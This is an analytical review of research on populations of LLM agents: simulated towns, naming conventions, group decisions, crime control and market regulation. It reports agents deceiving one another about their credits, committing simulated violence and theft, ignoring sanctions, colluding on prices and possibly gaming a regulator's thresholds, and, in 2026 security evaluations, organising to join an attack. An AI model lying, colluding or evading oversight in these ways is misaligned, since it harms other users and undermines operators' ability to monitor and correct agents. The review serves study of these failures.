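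The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but some of them lied. A language model searched the records of all five towns for deception, and the researchers checked its findings against the actual credit balances. In the Claude town they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent told others it had no credits and was about to shut down, when it still had some. They confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. An appeal sent to five agents counts as five cases, so the Claude figure comes from only a handful of episodes. The Grok agents reached their four cases in only four days.

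Credits changed hands most often in the mixed town, at 4.44 per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the Claude town. The mixed town also had the highest Gini coefficient, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.48 in the Claude town. The gap is wider than it looks because the researchers counted only survivors. The coefficient can reach 0.90 among ten agents but only 0.67 among three, so one of the mixed town's three survivors must have held nearly everything.

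### Living among other models

The mixed town had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules on violence, theft and arson.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

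Akkil and colleagues call these changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. News reports focused on the Claude agents, which had committed no crimes in their own town. One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three of their violations in the mixed town. A Gemini agent called Flora had been burning down buildings, including Kade's home and the public library, which it burned down twice each. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from it twice.

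That is weak evidence for a change in norms. Nobody had burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate there but never had a reason to. The counts are also very small, with three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, one would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and there would be none about a quarter of the time. The company's summary goes beyond this evidence in suggesting that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

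The Grok agents changed far more, and their violation rate fell by a factor of ten in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they describe the same town as having a high-violation majority. Retaliation may be a simpler explanation. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day and was immediately punched back, and threats and a theft followed within about an hour and a quarter. A feud like this needs two agents willing to continue it, and most of the possible partners in the mixed town ran on other models.

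Agents on the same model behaved differently. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the agent-by-agent count, while the third Gemini agent committed three. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and the third agent in 0.6%, a larger difference than between the Gemini and Grok towns. The rates in the table therefore depend heavily on which agents ran on which model.

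### What one reported run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran every version of the town several times but published only one run of each, which they chose themselves and describe as representative. They say that the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They do not report how many other runs there were or how those ended. The ten agents in a town also do not count as ten separate tests, since one punch can start a feud that draws in the rest.

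One run is still enough to show that towns with identical rules can turn out differently, and that an agent with a clean record in one town can steal in another. The contrast between ten survivors and none is also too large to dismiss as noise if, as the researchers say, it recurred. But a single published run is not enough to rank the models, which the researchers do not claim to do, or to estimate how much the other agents in a town affect an agent's conduct. All the models were also cheaper versions that have since been superseded.

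### A preference that appears with experience

Some agents in the simulated towns clearly behaved badly, but the naming experiments mentioned earlier show how a population can become biased even when its members seem neutral. In the main version of the experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents on the same model played a guessing game in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its prompt did not mention the larger group.

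With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, though each would win about a tenth of the runs if the letters were interchangeable. Individual agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2, an old model from Meta, had shown no significant preference among the letters before their first game.

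To find out where the preference came from, the researchers reduced the choice to Q or M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. That figure was 48.7% after one game and 56.3% after two. After their first game, agents almost always kept their letter if they had matched their partner and almost always switched if they had not. The imbalance appeared mainly among agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but those that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Once M was slightly more common, agents that chose it matched more often and so kept choosing it, until every agent used it.

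Each agent therefore had the bias in how it responded to certain histories, but a test without any history could not reveal it. A developer could in principle test a single agent with every possible history. With two letters and a memory of five games, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, which is manageable. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion, so in practice it may be easier to run the population and see what happens.

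An established convention can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. For Llama 3 it could be as low as 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, while for Llama 2 it could be as high as 67%. The choice between Q and M has no consequences, but the researchers suggest testing conventions about gender or race next, where a bias that appears only in a group could do harm.

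### Thirty agents with one idea

Agents can also cause trouble together without influencing each other. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents gave their code branch the same name without having agreed on it. In other tests, agents were free to write about anything, and several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to each build something impressive, over half chose to build either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents on similar projects then ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

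Agents that rarely make mistakes can still be dangerous as a population if they all make the same mistake together. Suppose each of 30 purchasing agents has a 1% chance of paying a certain kind of fake invoice. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more of them pay is about one in 300, and it is practically impossible that all 30 do. If all 30 respond in the same way, there is a 1% chance that every one of them pays. The expected number of mistakes is 0.3 in both cases, and testing one agent would not show the developer which case applies.

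Real agents, with their different histories and models, fall somewhere between these extremes. Uniformity also has a benefit, since a developer who finds a shared flaw can correct it in every copy. But until the flaw is corrected, an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

Anderson distinguishes two ways many agents could start misbehaving at about the same time. Bad ideas may spread from agent to agent, or something in their shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, may affect them all directly. An agent that monitors others should therefore run on a different model, preferably from a different family, so that it is less likely to fail when they do. Something like this happened in 2026, when agents in real security evaluations organised among themselves and joined in an attack, though Anderson thinks they were probably already misbehaving to some extent.

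### The fact that only one agent knows

Suppose four agents have to choose between two suppliers. All four know that supplier A is cheap and quick, and one of them also knows that A is about to go bankrupt. The group should choose supplier B, but it will do so only if that agent recognises the importance of what it knows, mentions it, and persuades the other three, who already agree on A. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

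Anthropic gave groups of four agents such problems about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking between the two options at random. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents were competent and had no reason to deceive one another, but the groups chose wrongly because the facts were divided among their members.

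Human groups also spend much more time on what everybody already knows than on what only one member knows, according to a review of experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod cited in *Consilience* (2026). *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave the same three problems to people and to agents running on GPT-4.1. When the facts were divided among them, 12.5% of people and 0.8% of agents chose correctly. With all the facts, 60.4% of people and 73.3% of agents did. The agents were somewhat better than people at reasoning from complete information, but the shared facts misled almost all of them when the rest were divided. Those answers were given before any discussion, so they measure the initial pull towards the wrong option, not how well the groups overcame it.

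Anthropic also tested whether agents trust each other too much. An agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could notice contradictions. Nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

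Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. That is true of a general change in trust, but Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so its advantage must come from judging which messages to believe. As models improve, they need not get worse at one test to get better at the other. A group of weaker agents still needs another way to bring out what each member knows, such as asking every agent to report its private information before anyone states a preference.

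### Majorities, experts and job titles

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for failures of this kind in 15 situations modelled on workplaces and markets. The team comes from several universities and companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Most of their experiments were small, with three to ten runs per condition, and several used models that are now old.

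In a test of conformity, ten agents had to decide whether a news story was true. Seven relied on popular outlets, where the false story had spread widely, and three checked specialist sources that had corrected it. Another agent summarised their arguments and gave a verdict. It wrongly accepted the story in six of ten runs, although it was not instructed to follow the majority.

A companion experiment on a faulty smartphone shows that conformity can correct a mistake as well as cause one. A moderator began with a preference for one of two repairs and listened to ten agents, most of whom favoured the other. It switched to the majority's choice in all four runs where the majority was wrong and in three of the four where the majority was right.

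Deference to authority was more extreme. Five agents handled a medical case one after another. The second proposed the treatment that the guidelines recommend, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong prejudices, proposed a worse one. The last two agents checked the plan and wrote the final version. They never chose the worse treatment in ten runs that didn't mention the doctor's standing. They chose it in all ten runs where their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though those instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

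Agents also strayed from their roles. In a simulated warehouse, one agent was assigned to fetch items and another to pack them. The packer worked faster and lost points whenever it was idle. Packers on Gemini 2.5 Flash started fetching items themselves in nine of ten runs, while those on GPT-4o-mini never did and lost points waiting. Huang and colleagues count the packers that helped as failures. But only the names "picker" and "packer" told the agents to keep to their jobs, and many warehouse managers would want the packer to help. The problem is clearer in another experiment, in which an agent divided the work on a market report among three others. In all 18 trials, they duplicated at least some of each other's work.

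The most direct comparison between a model alone and the same model in a group concerns ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a town whose name several places share. Working alone, GPT-4o asked what the user meant. As part of a chain of agents, it never asked in any of four scenarios, each run three times. For example, the planning agent picked one Springfield and the booking agents made reservations there. Each agent had a narrow job and could speak only once, so dividing the work removed a habit that protects users in an ordinary chat.

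Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent such failures by themselves, and the conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, recommends designing safer mechanisms rather than safer agents. The unclear requests support this conclusion, because the model already had the right habit and the arrangement suppressed it. The medical case supports it less, because removing a description of one colleague from two agents' instructions was enough to prevent every error.

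## Do the results come from the agents or from the settings?

In the medical case, the agents chose the worse treatment in every run or in none, depending on how their instructions described one colleague. Anyone who builds an agent society makes many similar choices, including what agents may do, what they earn and how long they can survive without earning. Researchers study some of these settings and choose others only to keep the simulation running, but those other settings can affect the results just as much.

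### From properties to parameters

Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn the four properties of an agent society into parameters, so that they can change one and measure the effect. Researchers can't adjust autonomy directly, but they can adjust how many actions an agent may take and how often the platform audits it. They can represent governance as a set of rules, communication channels between agents and a policy for settling disputes. The other settings in the table come from experiments on agent populations. Most of the measures come from Akkil and colleagues, who scored their simulated towns on eleven indicators.

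| Property | Settings | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Whether agents should maximise their own credits or the group's; what each action earns | Credits given to others per day; Gini coefficient |
| Rules and governance | Which rules the software enforces; the size of penalties; the chance of proving a violation; who can message whom | Violations; share of votes in favour of proposals |
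| Autonomy | Number of permitted actions; time between audits | Share of tools that at least three agents used; refused actions |
| Scale and complexity | Number of agents; length of the run | Survivors; share of possible relationships that agents formed |

The same setting can count as both autonomy and governance. Removing the tool for setting fire to buildings reduces agents' autonomy, but it also gives the town a new rule that nobody can break. Lee and colleagues treat audits as a limit on autonomy, though audits could equally count as governance. A claim that "less autonomy reduced crime" is therefore ambiguous, and it is safer to name the setting that changed.

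### Too strict, too loose or too complicated

Lee and colleagues also want balanced settings, because rules that are too strict leave nothing to observe. If the software blocks every crime, the crime count is zero for any model, so a researcher has to count attempts instead. In one simulated town with such software, agents attempted 75 crimes in one run, nine in another and three in a third, but the crime count was zero in all three.

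If the rules are too weak, agents may have no reason to deal with one another. Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped giving each other energy when running out of it had no effect.

Too much complexity makes it hard to tell what caused a result. Akkil and colleagues gave the agents in their simulation, Emergence World, live weather, news and internet access. They accept that they cannot cleanly trace long-term behaviour in such a world to any single process inside it, though they can switch the outside signals off. Having many agents can cause similar trouble. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents but fails when many flood the channel to get in first.

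Lee and colleagues do not discuss one risk of the search for balance. They want settings under which interesting behaviour can appear, and the obvious way to find them is to keep adjusting the settings until it does. The appearance of the behaviour is then no longer a discovery, though the researcher can still learn how it responds to further changes.

### A town tuned until it was violent

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, wanted a violent town to test ways of controlling crime. The Grok town in Emergence World was an obvious choice because it had collapsed within days, but its software was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published prompts, agent profiles, constitution and logs. Their version had ten agents on a newer Grok model, 39 tools instead of more than 120, and runs of two or three simulated days instead of 15.

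The researchers made energy run down five times faster to fit events into the shorter time. An agent took one turn an hour, went from full energy to none in six hours, and died after ten more hours at zero. The first pilot runs went badly, and the researchers made a series of changes before the main studies.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Every agent starved in the first two pilot runs | Work shifts that paid credits |
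| Crime gave the offender nothing of value | A reward for crime |
| Hugs, kisses and flirting also earned Influence, a status score | A lower reward for them than for a crime |
| Agents died with credits they could have spent on energy | Automatic recharging for agents with credits |

The size of the crime reward depended on a multiplier, *g*. A punch or a threat earned 20*g* points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a theft brought in up to 10*g* credits. The researchers decided in advance to try values of 1, 2 and 4 and to use the lowest that produced at least ten crimes a day without enforcement. That value was 4, so a punch earned 80 points.

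In the five main runs that used this reward and had no enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes in 15 simulated days, or about 13 a day. The researchers had aimed for close to this level, so the figure is weak evidence of how violent Grok agents are. They also adjusted the town until it resembled the original, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the copy is accurate. They say their results only compare conditions inside the new town.

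It is unclear whether the reward caused the crime. The researchers ran six pairs of towns, in which Influence had its usual effects in one town and no effects in the other. Crime was lower without the effects in three pairs and higher in the other three. With results this variable, a pilot run could have passed the threshold of ten crimes a day by chance.

Most simulations need some tuning of this kind to work at all. Hyland-Wood and colleagues were unusually open about theirs, publishing all 16 pilot runs and registering their hypotheses before each main study. That openness matters because all three helped design the commercial technology they were testing, and a town full of crime is a good setting for demonstrating its usefulness.

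The researchers also checked whether they had over-tuned the town. At first, agents could report a crime only at the police station. In a later study they could report from anywhere, and the main patterns remained. But the police station rule came from the original town's documentation, so this check does not cover the settings the researchers tuned themselves, such as the reward for crime. A better check would repeat a few runs with *g* at 1 and 2.

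### One role, nine crimes in ten

An agent named Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second study's 26 runs, or about 32 per run. The other nine agents each averaged fewer than one crime every two runs. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. The town's crime figures therefore mostly measure how Anchor followed that instruction.

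Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the crime came more from the profile than from the rewards. The figures support this, but the profile cannot be the whole explanation. The profile came from Emergence World, where every town had the same ten roles, yet the agents in the Claude town committed no crimes. The profile may lead to violence only with some models.

Testing this would require at least four versions of the town, using Grok and another model, each with and without the instruction. Every run in these studies used Grok and included Anchor, so the studies cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the role. They also provide little evidence about how a population with many occasional offenders would behave.

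### The same settings, different results

In their first study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the town three times with no enforcement and no reward for crime. The settings were identical except for the seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. The agents committed 33 crimes in one run, four in another and none in the third. Between two and seven agents survived each run. A researcher who had run the town only once could have found many crimes or none.

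Fixing the seed does not remove this variation, because the language model's answers also vary. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which four agents ran a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. In such chains, small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in what companies order. Amar measured this by dividing the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand.

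Amar then repeated some games with the same seeds, prompts and settings. With GPT-6 Luna, the factory's ratio in one game was 6.9 the first time and 113.4 the second, and the supplier's ratio in another rose from 8.0 to 134.2. These differences were large enough to reverse a conclusion. In one set of runs, a fire at the supplier's plant appeared to make the factory's orders about six times as erratic, while in the other it made almost no difference. Each set had only three seeds, and some failed calls to the model had affected the games without a fire in the first set.

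In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed because the model reached the limit on answer length. The software recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing, and also as a broken rule. If Amar had not counted failed calls separately, an effect of the length limit would have appeared in the results as the model's behaviour.

Small details of a prompt can affect the outcome more than chance does. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the naming game of Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the original prompt, which told the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, seven of 20 populations settled on the letter M and the rest on Q. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 settled on M, and did so three times as fast.

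A researcher could easily make this change without noticing, since it is natural to address an agent as "you". Downes and colleagues also varied five other details, including the layout of the agent's memory and how the software paired agents, but none had an effect distinguishable from chance in 20 runs. Ye and colleagues found huge effects from the layout of an agent's description, but only small ones from how its memory was presented.

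Readers of published work often cannot check such details. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and checked whether another researcher could work out how each one built its prompts and interpreted the model's answers. In 77% of cases, the researcher would have to guess at least some of this. The figure is approximate because one person did all the scoring.

### Moltbook, where nobody controls the settings

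Researchers cannot run the same Moltbook population twice. Tens of thousands of owners choose the models and write the prompts, and some may tell their agents what to post. Researchers therefore have to infer the causes of the agents' behaviour from the public record.

Li used the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from the more numerous human-influenced ones. The method leaves out 82% of accounts because they posted fewer than five times. Nobody knows the correct label for any of the rest, so we can't calculate how often the method is wrong. The result also depends on the length of the observation period. Extending it from 10 to 14 days lowered the autonomous share among the accounts already observed by 4.7 percentage points.

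Li's main check relied on irregular accounts returning early after a shutdown of the site. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. Li attributes this rise to those agents needing no manual help to return, which is hard to reconcile with Li's statement that the platform had reset every agent's login. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since Li calls it 44 hours but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart.

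Some of the other evidence does not depend on this classification. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. As with Anchor, a total for the whole population mostly reflected a few members.

The platform influenced its agents too. Before the shutdown, 17% of posts contained phrases such as "my human". The agents may not have developed this custom themselves, because Moltbook's instruction file used similar language and suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

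In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a separate team, Li, Li and Zhou, asked whether Moltbook's agents changed one another. For each agent, they took a series of ten posts and picked out the three that other agents scored highest and the three they scored lowest. They then checked whether the next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the scores and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, so the agents did not seem to learn from votes.

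Commenting on a post also did not influence what an agent wrote later. The agent's next 20 posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes seems to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt, not on its contact with other agents. They cannot say which of the two matters more, because neither is visible on Moltbook.

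Their comparison with shuffled scores is a strength, but the result has other possible explanations. They assume that no people take part, but an agent would also seem to ignore votes if its owner dictated its posts or if it never looked at its scores. However, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that earlier work found that agents do shift towards the kind of content that gets upvotes.

### Sixteen combinations, eighty runs

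A simulated society allows a much cleaner test, because the researcher can set every property. Suppose each of the four properties has two levels.

| Property | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Maximise the town's credits | Maximise your own credits |
| Rules and governance | Written rules only | Fines for violations |
| Autonomy | 20 permitted actions | 40 permitted actions |
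| Scale and complexity | 10 agents | 50 agents |

Four settings with two values each give 16 combinations, and testing all of them is called a full factorial design. Each combination needs several runs because identical settings can give very different results. Five runs of each combination make 80 runs for one model.

The alternative that needs fewer runs is to start from one baseline and change one property at a time. This takes five settings, or 25 runs, but it cannot show whether the effect of one property depends on another. Fei and colleagues found such a dependence when they organised teams of agents according to seven historical political systems. The best and worst systems differed by more than 57 percentage points on the same model, but the ranking of the systems changed with the model and the task.

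The full design also uses its runs more efficiently. To measure the effect of fines, a researcher compares the 40 runs with fines to the 40 without. The same 80 runs, divided differently, then serve to measure the effect of each other property. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the difference between two averages of *n* runs each is

SE = *s* × √(2/*n*)

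The standard error of the difference between two group averages is 0.63*s* with five runs per group and 0.22*s* with 40, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. In five runs with identical rules, Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, an average of 52 with a standard deviation of about 52. If every setting varied this much, the standard error would be about 33 crimes with five runs per group and 12 with 40. A measure that halved crime, from 52 to 26, would be indistinguishable from random variation in the smaller comparison but would probably be detectable in the larger one. A researcher changing one property at a time would need 40 runs of each of the five settings, or 200 in total, to match the larger comparison's precision.

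Adding agents to a town does not add independent tests, because the agents interact. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about copies of one model. It also describes a useful control in which agents get extra rounds of private thinking but no contact with others. Without such a control, a change caused by extra thinking could be mistaken for an effect of interaction.

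Eighty runs would still leave the wording of the prompts untested. A second version of every prompt would double the total to 160, and repeating the whole test on four models would bring it to 640. The second version should keep the incentives the same, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) did when it changed the description of an agent or a game but not the payoffs.

Published studies usually don't run every combination of settings many times. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested every combination of four on/off features, but ran each only once because runs were expensive. Some combinations were duplicates, since agents that make no declarations cannot lie in them. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) ran two versions of a society of 18 agents five times each, changing only how skills were distributed. Downes and colleagues changed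 one detail at a time, with 20 runs of each version. They estimate that testing every combination of their six choices would have meant 64 versions, or 1,280 runs at 20 runs each.

Studies rarely test every combination of settings unless runs are short and use little compute. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) tested every combination of seven group sizes, from eight to 512 agents, seven kinds of network and about 400 tasks. It ran each combination five times, for a total of about 98,000 runs. Each run lasted only 20 steps, and the agents worked together on tasks such as coding and planning instead of pursuing goals of their own.

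For a small town, 80 runs are affordable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues completed 79 main runs, though across four studies with different rules. In the third study, they capped spending at $10 for a two-day run and later raised the cap to $14 for some runs. At the higher cap, 80 runs would cost at most $1,120. A 15-day town with three times as many tools, or a town with 50 agents, would cost far more.

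## Can rules and sanctions govern agent populations?

A platform can prevent a harmful action, or punish it afterwards to try to deter agents from taking it. Prevention makes the action impossible, as when a booking system refuses a second reservation in the same name, so it works whatever the agents' goals are. Deterrence works only if agents respond to penalties.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

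The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that punishment deters when a crime costs the offender more than it brings in. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for firms that collude as

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that a regulator acts, *S* is what the firm then loses and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose the extra profit is 100. A fine of 300 with a chance of one in two costs the firm 150 on average, and so does a fine of 3,000 with a chance of one in 20. By this arithmetic, the two should deter equally well.

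Hyland-Wood and colleagues start from research on crime, which finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This is probably because people who expect to get away with a crime have little reason to think about the penalty, which would come much later anyway. But certainty is hard to achieve. In New South Wales, legal action begins within 90 days for only about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person. Software can record everything an agent does, so an agent society could come much closer to certainty.

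### Crime stops but starvation continues

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with deterrence in the violent town they had rebuilt and tuned for the purpose. They tested their own enforcement system on a single Grok model. With prevention, the software blocked every punch, threat, theft and arson. Agents attempted 124 crimes over eight runs in the first two studies, and none succeeded.

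That result follows from the design, because prevention made it impossible for agents to punch anyone. The more informative finding is that many agents died even with prevention. In the first study, an average of five of the ten agents survived with prevention and four without it. One of the towns with no crime lost seven agents, all because they ran out of energy. The towns with prevention stopped collapsing only in the second study, after the researchers made it easier for agents to recharge.

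Prevention also has to cover the alternatives to a forbidden action. In some towns the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of them the agents started punching after they used up their threats. The software could easily detect these crimes because each had its own tool. But agents send lies through the same messaging tool as honest messages, and a collusive price looks like any other price. Where software cannot distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones in advance, deterrence may be the only option.

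### An offender that punishment did not change

In the towns with deterrence, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. Some of these towns relied on witnesses, and the software accepted true reports at the rate at which police in New South Wales act on that kind of crime. The others recorded every action, so a true report always succeeded. In the second study, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and in the third they could report from anywhere. The table counts the agent Anchor separately because it committed most of the crimes.

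| Town | Crimes per day by Anchor | Crimes per day by the other nine | Crimes reported | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 10.1 | 2.6 | – | – |
| Witnesses, police station only | 16.6 | 1.2 | 16% | 40% |
| Record, police station only | 16.7 | 0.6 | 4% | 100% |
| Witnesses, report from anywhere | 12.6 | 2.8 | 32% | 42% |
| Record, report from anywhere | 10.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 92% |

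Punishment did not stop Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study. Agents that reoffended did so a median of one game hour after a sanction. Eight sanctions were followed by no further crime, but seven of these came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict that its profile called for. Offenders also made 32 attacks on agents that had reported them in the third study.

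The other nine agents may have responded, since they committed fewer crimes in both kinds of town with certain proof than in the town without enforcement. However, the agents in those towns were also told that a reported crime "is always proven". In the second study, there were only 11 proven reports in 15 simulated days in the towns with a record, so the agents had little punishment to learn from. The sentence in their instructions is more likely to be the cause than the penalties. The numbers are also small, and the third study had no town without enforcement for comparison.

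Crime fell from 154 to 118 between the towns in the last two rows. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop to the other nine agents, but their totals only partly support this, because Anchor accounted for 19 of the 36 fewer crimes. The other agents' crime did fall by a much larger proportion, 61% compared with 15% for Anchor. Total crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, which would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

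The penalties may also have been too weak to test deterrence properly. An offender gained 80 points of Influence, the town's status score, from a threat and lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. With certain proof, the expected loss would have matched the gain once agents reported 38% of threats. That probably would not have changed Anchor, though, because removing the benefits of Influence had not clearly reduced crime either.

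### Fines that work on profit-seekers

Deterrence worked much better in a market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the set-up of Lin and colleagues, where two firms sell two products and tend to specialise in one each. After each round, a simple program checked how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated the market for each product was. If the signs of collusion persisted, a firm received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a five-round suspension. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines.

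The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, with three models in six pairings, and scored collusion from 0 to 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

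The written ban made the GPT-5 Mini firms collude more, whereas the score fell under the regulator in all six pairings. The regulator had to punish often to achieve this, acting in 81 of the 90 runs and issuing 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

Harm to buyers may have fallen less than these figures suggest, because the score measures the same specialisation and concentration that the regulator punishes. A firm could lower its score by making some of each product, even if prices did not fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

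Even so, this case differs from Anchor's in two ways. The regulator detected violations itself, so it did not need victims to come forward, and it took away profit, which the firms' instructions told them to pursue. The Grok firms responded to fines, which suggests that Anchor ignored its penalties because of its profile rather than because it ran on Grok, though the two studies used different Grok models. Garra's pricing agents likewise lowered their prices when penalties cut their profits. An operator that relies on deterrence therefore needs to know what goals the agents pursue, which the users who write their instructions do not have to reveal.

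### Guarantees, contracts and reputations

Instead of punishing agents, a platform can help them make promises they cannot break. *CoopEval* compared ways of doing this, and the restaurant assistants from the beginning can illustrate two of them. Each assistant earned 3 if both held one table and 1 if both grabbed many. If only one grabbed many, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

A mediator is a program that chooses on behalf of any assistant that delegates to it. Suppose the mediator holds one table for each assistant if both delegate, but grabs many tables for an assistant that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, A earns the same by delegating as by grabbing tables itself. Delegating is never worse for A and sometimes better, so a selfish assistant has good reason to delegate.

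A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both assistants agree that if one grabs while the other holds back, the one that grabs must pay the other 3. Grabbing alone now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from holding back. If the other grabs, holding back earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from grabbing too. Whatever the other does, each assistant now does better by holding back.

In the experiment, the agents proposed mediators and contracts and voted on them, and the software enforced the winning proposal. Six models played four social dilemmas with one another. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

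| Arrangement | Share of the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| A single game with no mechanism | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records of past partners' behaviour too | 23% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under each of these mechanisms, but reputation failed because the agents did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Giving them more history made the results worse. Operators of online markets that rely on ratings would therefore be unwise to assume that agents use those ratings as people do.

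The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever model earned the most. With mediation, contracts or repeated games, the population reached at least 99% of the possible gains, because users abandoned the models that handled the mechanism badly. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, a similar process spread selfish strategies through large groups. Competition between models can help or harm cooperation, depending on which behaviour the rules reward.

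### Eighteen traders and a guarantor

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar institutions in a larger market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so they had to barter. A trader could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and the researchers gradually added 16 programmed cheats. A mediator could guarantee a trade for free if both sides chose to use it. The table gives the average honest agent's total benefit.

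| Institution | First 50 rounds (no cheats) | Last 50 rounds (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None, only messages | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
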